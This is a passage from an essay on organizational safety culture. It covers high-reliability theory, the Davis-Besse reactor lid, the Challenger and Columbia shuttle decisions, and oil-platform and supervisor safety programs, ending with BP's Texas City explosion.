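In the 1980s the Berkeley researchers Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts went to sea on US aircraft carriers to learn how crews averaging about 20 years old, many of them new to the job, could launch and land jets on a crowded deck with so few serious accidents. They published their main account in 1987. The ship had a strict formal hierarchy, but when aircraft were landing, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, and even a very junior sailor could stop a landing. Several people watched each critical step. Constant turnover also helped, because it forced the crew to keep training and questioning its procedures.

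Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm tell the story of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft overhead to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and honored the seaman in a ceremony the next day. If a crew publicly praises an admission like this, caution and honesty can become marks of status, just as daring can.

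The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had analyzed Three Mile Island for the Kemeny Commission, thought that even a crew like this one couldn't prevent every accident in some systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system is dangerous when it combines interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can see at the time, with tight coupling, in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires rigid central control, so an organization can't fully meet both needs. Safety devices can make a system more dangerous by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added for safety came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

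In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of US nuclear weapons. No US nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to favor the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many near misses in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm that sounded there sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also argued that organizations learn less from such events than they should, because people hide what went wrong to protect themselves and their units.

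The two sides disagree less than their supporters sometimes suggest. The Berkeley researchers studied how some crews do unusually well, and didn't claim that those crews would never fail. Perrow claimed that certain accidents will happen eventually, which is compatible with decades of success. His theory is therefore hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the accident hasn't happened yet. Sagan's argument is easier to test, because it predicts that outsiders who gain access to a successful organization's files will find things its leaders didn't know or didn't disclose.

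### A hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

INPO had been inspecting Davis-Besse for more than 20 years when, on 7 March 2002, the plant's staff found a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor's lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), another report by the congressional auditors, explains the cause. Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the reaction. Some of the acid had leaked through cracked tubes and, probably over several years, eaten through the lid's six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

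This near miss came after plenty of warning. Acid deposits had built up on the lid and kept clogging the plant's air monitors. In 2000 the NRC's inspector at the site saw a picture of rust and acid on the lid, but NRC inspectors did not know what such signs could mean. The agency considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer", so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the NRC had considered this type of damage in 1993 but judged it unlikely because they expected someone to notice the leaks first.

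In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown at the end of March, but agreed with the NRC on mid-February. The NRC's own estimate of the risk of waiting was above the level it normally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought that estimate was too low.

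In a confidential report, INPO blamed the plant for putting production ahead of safety and warned that the problem might exist elsewhere, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002), which covered the report after someone leaked it to The New York Times. The diagnosis was honest but came after the discovery. Since INPO keeps its grades private, outsiders can't easily check whether it had marked the plant down on earlier visits. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the lid, and paid $28 million to settle the criminal case.

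The episode supports Sagan's view more than Perrow's, because the corrosion was slow, visible and simple enough to understand. Supporters of high-reliability theory could reply that Davis-Besse clearly wasn't a high-reliability organization, but the label can't explain why an organization is safe if researchers withdraw it whenever something goes wrong.

### The answer keys at Charleston

Rickover's training program had a cheating scandal in 2014, nearly 30 years after his death. In February the navy announced that sailors at its reactor training site near Charleston, South Carolina, had cheated on a qualifying exam for senior supervisors. The suspects were experienced enlisted sailors who worked there as instructors. By August investigators had found that sailors had shared the answers for at least seven years, and the navy was expelling at least 34 people.

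Rickover had expected some cheating. In 1979 he told Congress that the program kept a bank of exam questions and answers, limited how often examiners could reuse them, and embossed some signatures on training records to prevent improper signing. Neither these measures nor the yearly inspections stopped the cheating in Charleston. The navy learned of it because a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

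A strict system can encourage this kind of fraud, because a sailor who fails an exam may lose his standing and his career, while one who copies the answers usually gets away with it. In a related case in 2007, sailors on the submarine USS Hampton skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry and then forged the records. Neither case led to a reactor accident, and cheating on a written test doesn't prove that these instructors couldn't run a plant. But both Rickover's program and SUBSAFE depend heavily on signed records, which are unreliable if a crew's norms allow people to sign for things they haven't done.

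### Money, regulation and better machines

The record has several possible explanations besides culture, and money is a strong one in civilian power. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million, so owners would want fewer of them whatever they thought about safety. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that earned more by generating more power. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes raised reactors' output by about 10% relative to reactors still under the old rules. INPO inspected both groups, so it can't account for the difference. But the market changes can't explain most of the fall in scrams, which came earlier, in the 1980s.

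The effects of regulation are harder to separate from those of INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better control rooms, emergency procedures and simulator training in the same years that INPO was starting its visits. Every US utility with a reactor joined INPO, so there are no American plants without INPO inspections to use as a comparison. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything his agency does, but he was also using the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections.

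Better designs explain little of the civilian improvement, because nearly all the reactors running in 2000 had been ordered before Three Mile Island, though their owners had modified them. Design may explain much more of the navy's record. The Soviet navy ran submarine reactors in the same decades and had several serious accidents, including a coolant failure aboard K-19 in 1961 that killed eight men within weeks. Its crews had worse equipment and different training and discipline, and no one can say how much each contributed to the accidents.

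Secrecy might make both records look better than they are. It could hide near misses, and at both Davis-Besse and Charleston people hid things from their own inspectors for years. It can't do much to hide a civilian plant's shutdowns or power output, which other companies and the regulator can see.

Culture is most persuasive as an explanation of how these organizations turned outside pressure into daily habits. Fear of another accident gave the utilities a motive to improve, but they still needed to learn how to train control-room crews. INPO supplied that knowledge, then used embarrassment and insurance costs to make executives act on it. Admirers of INPO have tried to apply its lessons to other industries, including AI in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025).

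The arrangement depends on companies believing that an accident at any one of them would hurt them all, and some newcomers are not convinced. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, which had not joined, said it was too early to commit until the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

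## How NASA came to accept known faults on the Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. NASA and its contractor had been measuring damage to these joints for years, whereas the inspector at Davis-Besse had seen rust and acid without knowing what they could mean. Each time they found damage, NASA and the contractor decided they had a reason to keep flying. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a problem it had known about since the first launch.

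### Nine years of warnings about a rubber ring

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The boosters traveled in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and putty was supposed to keep the flame away from them. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. NASA generally required shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the shuttle could survive one failure and still end the mission successfully, so the second ring had to hold if the first one leaked.

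In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Thiokol moved away from that expectation.

| When | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches instead of closing | Thiokol doubted that it mattered; they later used thicker shims and larger rings but kept the design |
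| November 1980 | The second ring might not seal once pressure passed 40% of its maximum | Listed the joint as having a backup anyway |
| November 1981, second flight | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | New tests confirmed that the second ring was not a reliable backup | Changed the listing, then waived the fail-safe rule |
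| February 1984, tenth flight | Gas had eroded rings in two joints | Accepted erosion on future flights, within a calculated limit |
| January 1985, launch at 53°F | Soot had blown past the first ring in several joints | Called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
| June 1985, inspection after an April flight | In a joint at the nozzle, the first ring had never sealed and the second was eroded | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |
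| August 1985 | Thiokol told headquarters that the lack of a good backup in the field joints was "most critical" | Kept flying while engineers worked on a new design |

The 1982 change should have been the hardest to accept, because it meant admitting that the joint broke the fail-safe rule. Headquarters approved the waiver less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work unless the parts fit together badly, and some Thiokol and Marshall documents used the old label long afterwards.

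One of the safety checks also made the damage more common. Workers pumped air between the rings to see whether they were seated properly. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so they raised the pressure, but this blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings in flight. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% to 88% as the test pressure went from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. Both organizations understood the connection but kept the higher pressure because it showed that the first ring could seal.

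The calculated safety margin was also thin. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, well over twice the worst erosion in any field joint. But in 1984 the reviewers had relied on a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. The nozzle ring that Thiokol inspected in June 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum, which had been calculated on the assumption that the ring would seal.

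Thiokol set up a task force that summer to fix the joints. In October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." The papers for Challenger's readiness review, on 15 January, did not mention the O-ring problems. Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was a mistake.

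### The night before the launch

On 27 January Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might be about 26°F at launch time. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared the effect to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. In flight, the ring had a fraction of a second to seal. Thiokol had tested how well a squeezed ring followed metal plates as they moved apart. It kept contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

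The Commission reconstructed that evening's conference call from testimony. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Someone objected that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more soot had got through on the cold flight, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

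George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning, though he would not launch over the company's objection. Mulloy thought Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. By his own account, he may have said they might have to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

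Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night "the roles kind of switched", and he was trying to prove that the motor would fail. Nobody could have proved that, because even if the cold gave the joint a one-in-five chance of failing, the flight would most likely have been safe. Missing evidence therefore counted in favor of launching, whereas under SUBSAFE, the navy's submarine program, it stops certification.

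Thiokol had the authority to stop the launch, since Hardy had said he would respect its objection, but its managers gave that authority up. Officials above Marshall could also have stopped the launch, but they never got the chance. At about 11:30 that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Houston, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the argument over the O-rings, which he considered settled at his own level.

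The managers had also been misled by the temperature record because they compared only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. These counts evidently cover only field joints, because the Commission's table lists nozzle damage on several more warm flights. The boosters from one of those 20 flights sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the other 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. The Commission estimated that the joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F.

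### Did managers break the rules or follow them?

Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who named the normalization of deviance, expected to find misconduct because the Commission's report had described managers under pressure who overrode their engineers and waived their own rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts changing her mind as she read the documents. In the 13th month of the project, she checked three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and found that NASA's procedures had allowed all of them.

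At NASA, a waiver was a signed record of an exception made after extra review, but the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". The phrase "acceptable risk" shocked some of the Commission's members. It appeared in risk assessments for every part of the shuttle because a procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge any remaining risk. Vaughan also found that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the earlier assessments. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the conference call, but the Commission sought testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch.

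Her explanation has three parts. First, engineers saw damage as a possible danger, analyzed it and judged it acceptable, and after the next safe flight that judgment became a precedent. Second, production pressure made it normal to trade safety against cost and schedule. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachute trouble, because losing a booster at sea was expensive and eroding a ring was not. Third, details were lost as information moved up the organization. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing on the cold-weather damage had been cut to a single page by the time it reached headquarters, and that page did not mention temperature.

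Vaughan doubted that NASA had a macho, risk-taking culture, because it delayed launches so often. It had put off Challenger's launch three times and the previous shuttle's seven times. The delays are a good argument against recklessness in general, but Vaughan later conceded that she could have looked further, since nearly all her evidence came from men.

Her argument that people followed the rules is weaker in places than she suggests. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a launch constraint was to stand until someone fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy instead waived the constraint by arguing that any new damage would stay within past experience, and the nozzle rings eroded again on four of the six flights. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, but it apparently did not.

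Vaughan also argues that "catastrophe" was a routine label for more than 700 shuttle parts, so Boisjoly's July 1985 memo did not strike its readers as a strong warning. But Boisjoly also wrote of "loss of human life" and his "honest and very real fear", which are not bureaucratic terms.

The opposing view is that the managers knowingly gambled. The Commission said they accepted rising risk because they had got away with it before. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of Marshall, concludes more carefully that managers "had known (or should have known)" the joints were hazardous. To gamble knowingly, the managers would have had to think the odds were bad, and there is little evidence that Mulloy or Hardy did. They seem to have believed their own analysis. The charge that they should have known is much easier to support, given the bench tests and the nozzle ring.

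Vaughan's account can also excuse too much. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) argues that fully understanding the disaster requires an ethical analysis of the decisions. Boisjoly, who read Vaughan's manuscript before publication, objected, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection was fair, because he and Thompson saw the danger even though they had the same culture, training and data as everyone else on the call.

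### What 24 safe flights could prove

The physicist Richard Feynman, who had reviewed the Dragon experiment at Los Alamos four decades earlier, sat on the Commission and wrote his own appendix to its report. In that appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

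By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. A simple estimate of its failure rate starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* flights with no failures, the estimated chance of failure on the next flight is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 26 after 24 flights. This is too pessimistic for anyone who knows something about rockets, but it shows how little 24 flights can establish by themselves. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p*, found much as for the navy's reactors, solves (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05 and is nearly 12%.

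| True chance of losing a shuttle, per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely before the first launch should afterward have given the managers' figure a 56% chance of being right. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

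A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought the rate might be about 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and that careful work might get it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that rockets with crews were different.

Counting the 24 flights as plain successes also discarded most of the information they provided. On seven of them, hot gas or soot had reached an O-ring in a field joint. Seven such flights without a loss are compatible, at the same 95% level, with a chance of disaster as high as 35% on each flight where this happened. Feynman compared relying on such successes to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

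Feynman was also annoyed by how officials used the term "safety factor". On the coldest flight, erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which an O-ring failed in tests, so they claimed a safety factor of three. But if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. He found similar reasoning about the main engines. Engineers had once counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure and later counted only a broken one.

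Feynman saw no sign of slipping standards in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each program as a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found as serious. Managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests, though, because the tests had gone so well. The software had to be ready for the same launches as the boosters, which suggests that schedule pressure alone does not explain the decline in standards for the boosters.

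### The same pattern with foam

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and the design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris. Foam or other debris hit Columbia on the first flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with usable photographs. Because the shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights.

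In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off near the front of the external tank and dented a booster. Managers asked for an analysis but let the next two shuttles fly before it was due. The second was Columbia. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam weighing between one and two pounds hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour.

Engineers saw the strike on film and asked for satellite images of the wing. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how managers turned them down, having concluded without adequate data that the damage could wait for repairs after landing. The engineers again had to prove there was a danger, this time without the pictures that might have proved it. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing its seven astronauts. When investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel that summer, it made a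 hole about 16 inches across.

After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and created a safety office at headquarters. The board found that by 2003 people again worried too little about departures from expected performance, safety staff said little at key meetings, and schedule pressure had returned. The headquarters office had no direct authority over the shuttle program, and safety staff at the centers got much of their funding from the programs they checked. NASA had also cut the shuttle workforce by about 40% over a decade. Managers were trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA had sent some of them a screensaver that counted down to the date.

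The board's conclusions closely match Vaughan's, but they don't independently support her theory. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. The foam history is still a useful test, because the part, the failure and most of the managers were different. After the board reported, a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

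### How near misses reassure people

Experiments suggest that the mistake is common outside NASA. In one of the studies of near misses that Georgetown researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a manager who had made questionable decisions about an unmanned spacecraft. One group read that the mission succeeded, another that a design flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because of the way it happened to face the sun, and a third that the same flaw ruined the mission. The decisions were identical, but people rated the manager whose spacecraft survived by chance well above the one whose mission failed.

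In another study, participants directed a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive through a dust storm that might wreck its wheels. Everyone had the same figures for the risk, but those who learned that the rover had already come through such storms were more willing to drive on. This is an error if the figures are right. If each storm carries a 10% risk, a rover has a 73% chance of surviving three, and the fourth still carries a 10% risk. NASA's managers had a somewhat better excuse, because nobody knew the shuttle's true risk and each safe flight provided a little information about it.

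How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. In experiments about hurricanes and oil drilling that Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported in 2012, people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. An engineer could have described an eroded O-ring either way. Thiokol's review charts listed the damage as acceptable, while Boisjoly, in his memo, treated it as a disaster that had nearly happened.

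### How organizations learn, and how fast they forget

In a 2010 study, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used more than 4,000 attempts to put rockets into orbit, from 1957 to the early 2000s, to test whether organizations learn more from success or from failure. They estimated how each launch's chance of failure depended on the organization's earlier successes and failures. Past failures improved later performance more than past successes did, and what organizations learned from failure lasted longer.

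The result fits NASA's response to Challenger, but it calls for some caution. New rockets fail often and improve quickly, so failures tend to come just before the fastest improvement. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Organizations that gave up after a few failures also had little chance to show what they had learned.

Estimates of how fast organizations forget vary widely. The best-known case is the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that if a yard stopped building, only about 3% of its know-how would remain after a year. In 2007 Peter Thompson used better records and put the loss at roughly 4% to 6% a month, which would leave about half to two-thirds after a year. Both studies measured productivity. Safety lessons may fade differently, because forgetting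 them may make no visible difference for years, whereas a yard notices at once if it has forgotten how to build ships.

### Since Columbia

NASA's later inquiries have found some of the same habits. In July 2013, water filled the helmet of the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano during a spacewalk and nearly drowned him. Water had appeared in his helmet a week earlier, but the team had blamed a leaking drink bag and gone ahead with the next spacewalk. NASA's investigators found that staff had come to regard small amounts of water in helmets as normal. Some were also reluctant to open a formal investigation because it took so much work.

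In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost some of its ability to maneuver as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Starliner's two earlier flights, both without crew, also had thruster faults. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), investigators of those faults had stopped before finding the cause or accepted an "unexplained anomaly".

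In February 2026, NASA released its investigators' report on the crewed flight. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and "cultural breakdowns". NASA had wanted two companies that could fly astronauts, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let that goal influence engineering decisions. According to Scientific American, he told reporters that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership. The investigators made 61 recommendations (Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar, 2026).

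NASA classified the Starliner flight as a "Type A" mishap, the category it had used for Challenger and Columbia. The flight was less serious than those disasters, but the category also covers any loss of control or damage above $2 million (KQ2). Nobody was hurt, and the crew regained control before docking. NASA then spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and decided not to risk the astronauts on the return trip. The capsule landed empty that September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

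## How oil platforms made safety a mark of competence, and which hazards they missed

In the 1990s an oil company set out to reduce injuries on its platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, and the effort changed how crew members earned one another's respect. Men who had earned it by out-shouting everyone else came to earn it by knowing the job and admitting mistakes. BP also reduced injuries, but an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, and another killed 11 on a rig drilling a BP well in 2010. Unlike NASA, which had misjudged damage it was measuring, BP was mostly measuring a different danger from the explosions that killed these people.

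### What earned respect offshore

Organizational researchers Robin Ely of Harvard and Debra Meyerson of Stanford published their main account of two of the platforms in 2010. According to Lee (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, they visited each platform five times over 19 months to interview the crew, and a woman on their team worked there for a month as an entry-level production operator. About 90% of the workforce was male. According to Harvard Magazine's *Manhood Reconsidered*, Ely had not planned to study masculinity, but after her first interviews in 2001 she called a colleague to ask where the masculinity had gone.

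The company had started its safety program in the mid-1990s, so the researchers relied on veterans' accounts of earlier years. One manager compared the old foremen to a pack of lions, led by whoever could intimidate the rest. An operator said that a man who didn't posture invited ridicule. For *How Learning to Be Vulnerable Can Make Life Safer* (2016), which identifies the company as Shell, NPR interviewed Tommy Chreene, who had started on Gulf rigs at 14. He once saw a pipe under tension catch a colleague by the ankle and spin him into a post, killing him. The crew got 15 minutes to mourn and then went back to work. Like the ironworkers who hid their fear on the beams, these men didn't ask for help or admit that a job was beyond them.

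The company taught every worker, even the newest, how to shut the platform down and told them all to do it if safety required it. It also stopped rewarding what one worker called "the biggest baddest roughnecks", and no longer promoted men who behaved too aggressively, because they discouraged others from speaking up. Facing danger had been one way to prove skill, but now the most respected worker, one operator said, was someone who knew what he was doing or took the time to find out.

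One platform had a "Millionaire Club" for workers whose mistakes had cost the company $1 million. Lee reports that membership carried no shame. New workers could learn from the joke that a man who made a very expensive mistake and admitted it could still belong to the crew.

The men talked about fear as well. On a rough helicopter flight, one of them said he didn't feel safe, and the others tried to fix the problem instead of teasing him. Another came back to work a few days after someone shot at his daughter. He told his team he might be distracted and asked them to keep him focused.

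NPR describes an unusual preparation for Ursa, a $1.45 billion deepwater platform that Shell began building in 1997. Its manager, Rick Fox, wanted to discuss drilling schedules with a leadership consultant, Claire Nuer, but she told him that his real problem was fear. Over the next year and a half, more than a hundred workers went to New Orleans for group sessions that ran from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. They talked about hungry childhoods and alcoholic parents. One participant, Chreene, wept over his son's terminal illness, and nobody mocked him. A manager became so exhausted that he forgot his own name and had to see a doctor. It is hard to know whether the crews needed these sessions, since Shell was also changing how it promoted people and teaching everyone how to stop work.

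### What an 84% fall in accidents can show

The company's accident rate fell by 84%, and production reached a record. Ely told NPR that productivity, efficiency and reliability also passed the industry's previous benchmark. This is at least evidence that a crew can work safely without producing less oil.

The 84% fall in the company's accident rate is weaker evidence that the program worked. Ely and Meyerson's 2008 article in the Harvard Business Review reports that the fall took place over 15 years, which averages between 11% and 12% a year. If better equipment and stricter contractors had cut accidents by 5% a year throughout the industry, the company's rate would have fallen by 54% without any program. The study had no control group of similar platforms to show how large this background trend was. The 84% also covers the whole company, whereas the researchers observed two platforms.

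Reporting could have distorted the figure in either direction. Workers may hide their injuries when their employer is campaigning to eliminate injuries, but they may also be more willing to report a cut hand if they can safely admit a million-dollar mistake.

The study is better evidence of how the crews behaved once the program was running than of how they behaved before it. Men might act differently for a visiting professor, but they would have found it difficult to keep that up for a month in front of a coworker. The account of the earlier period depends on memory, and people who like the new way may exaggerate how bad the old one was.

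Ely doubted how widely the findings apply, because the crews lived together for two weeks at a time and badly wanted to avoid being killed, an incentive office workers don't have. Adams later lived among the crew of a British drilling platform and, in *Four Distinct Cultures of Oilfield Masculinity, but Absent Hegemonic Masculinity* (2022), reported four ideas of how a man should do the job, three of which were associated with safe behavior. A crew can apparently work safely without everyone adopting the same new ideal of manhood.

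### Experiments with supervisors

Dov Zohar, who wrote the 1980 safety climate questionnaire, had meanwhile been testing a less dramatic method in studies with control groups. Failure to use the protective gear provided accounts for about 40% of work accidents, although people presumably want to avoid getting hurt. He reasoned that workers skip the gear because it immediately slows them down and makes them uncomfortable, while going without it nearly always ends well. A supervisor who notices and approves of safe work gives the worker an immediate reason to do it.

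Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tried this with 18 work groups in one company and used 18 others as controls. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers to describe their latest exchange with their supervisor. Each week the supervisors in the first 18 groups learned how often they had talked about safety. Their managers got the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority.

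The share of exchanges that dealt with safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly in those groups, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores improved. The control groups did not change. This is much stronger evidence of causation than the platform study provides, but it concerns minor injuries. Serious injuries are usually too rare to compare across 36 small groups.

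Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, repeated the method in three more companies, with feedback every two weeks for three months. One was an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors. In its refining section, the share of exchanges about safety rose from about 35% to 50% during the feedback and kept climbing to about 70% in the four months after it ended. The change may have lasted because senior managers had been receiving the results alongside production figures and could see that output wasn't suffering. The study compared the refinery with its own previous two months, so it was less able than the 2002 experiment to rule out the effects of other changes at the plant.

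*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication* (2014) describes a later 12-week experiment in a metalworking plant with 26 teams. Zohar and Polachek randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive two feedback sessions, and the feedback improved both climate scores and safety audit results.

| Average score | Feedback teams, before and after | Control teams, before and after |
|---|---|---|
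| Importance the supervisor gave to safety (1 to 3, rated by workers) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance the supervisor gave to speed (1 to 3, rated by workers) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Protection against hazards (1 to 10, rated by outside auditors) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The auditors' scores are the most convincing because the auditors did not know which teams had received feedback. One supervisor refused to take part, and the researchers swapped his team with another, which made the assignment slightly less random. They also report average teamwork ratings below 1 on a scale that starts at 1, which must be an error. They did not use injuries as an outcome.

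Before the audits began, the researchers also removed from the checklist every hazard that only senior management could fix. This was fair to the supervisors, but it means the trial covers only dangers a crew can control, such as badly stored materials and missing guards. It leaves out hazards such as obsolete equipment, which a crew can't approve the money to replace, however often its supervisor mentions safety.

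### Texas City

Engineers use "process safety" to mean preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases. "Personal safety" means preventing slips, falls, vehicle crashes and other accidents that usually hurt one person at a time.

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that processed gasoline ingredients. They overfilled a tall tower while a faulty gauge showed the liquid level falling. Flammable liquid spilled from an old vent stack and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. Contract workers had just returned to temporary trailers at the site after a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record, according to *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

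At the board's urging, BP appointed an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had held Rickover's old job as head of the navy's reactor program. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) surveyed workers and sent technical consultants to all five of BP's US refineries. It found that BP had greatly improved personal safety and then "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

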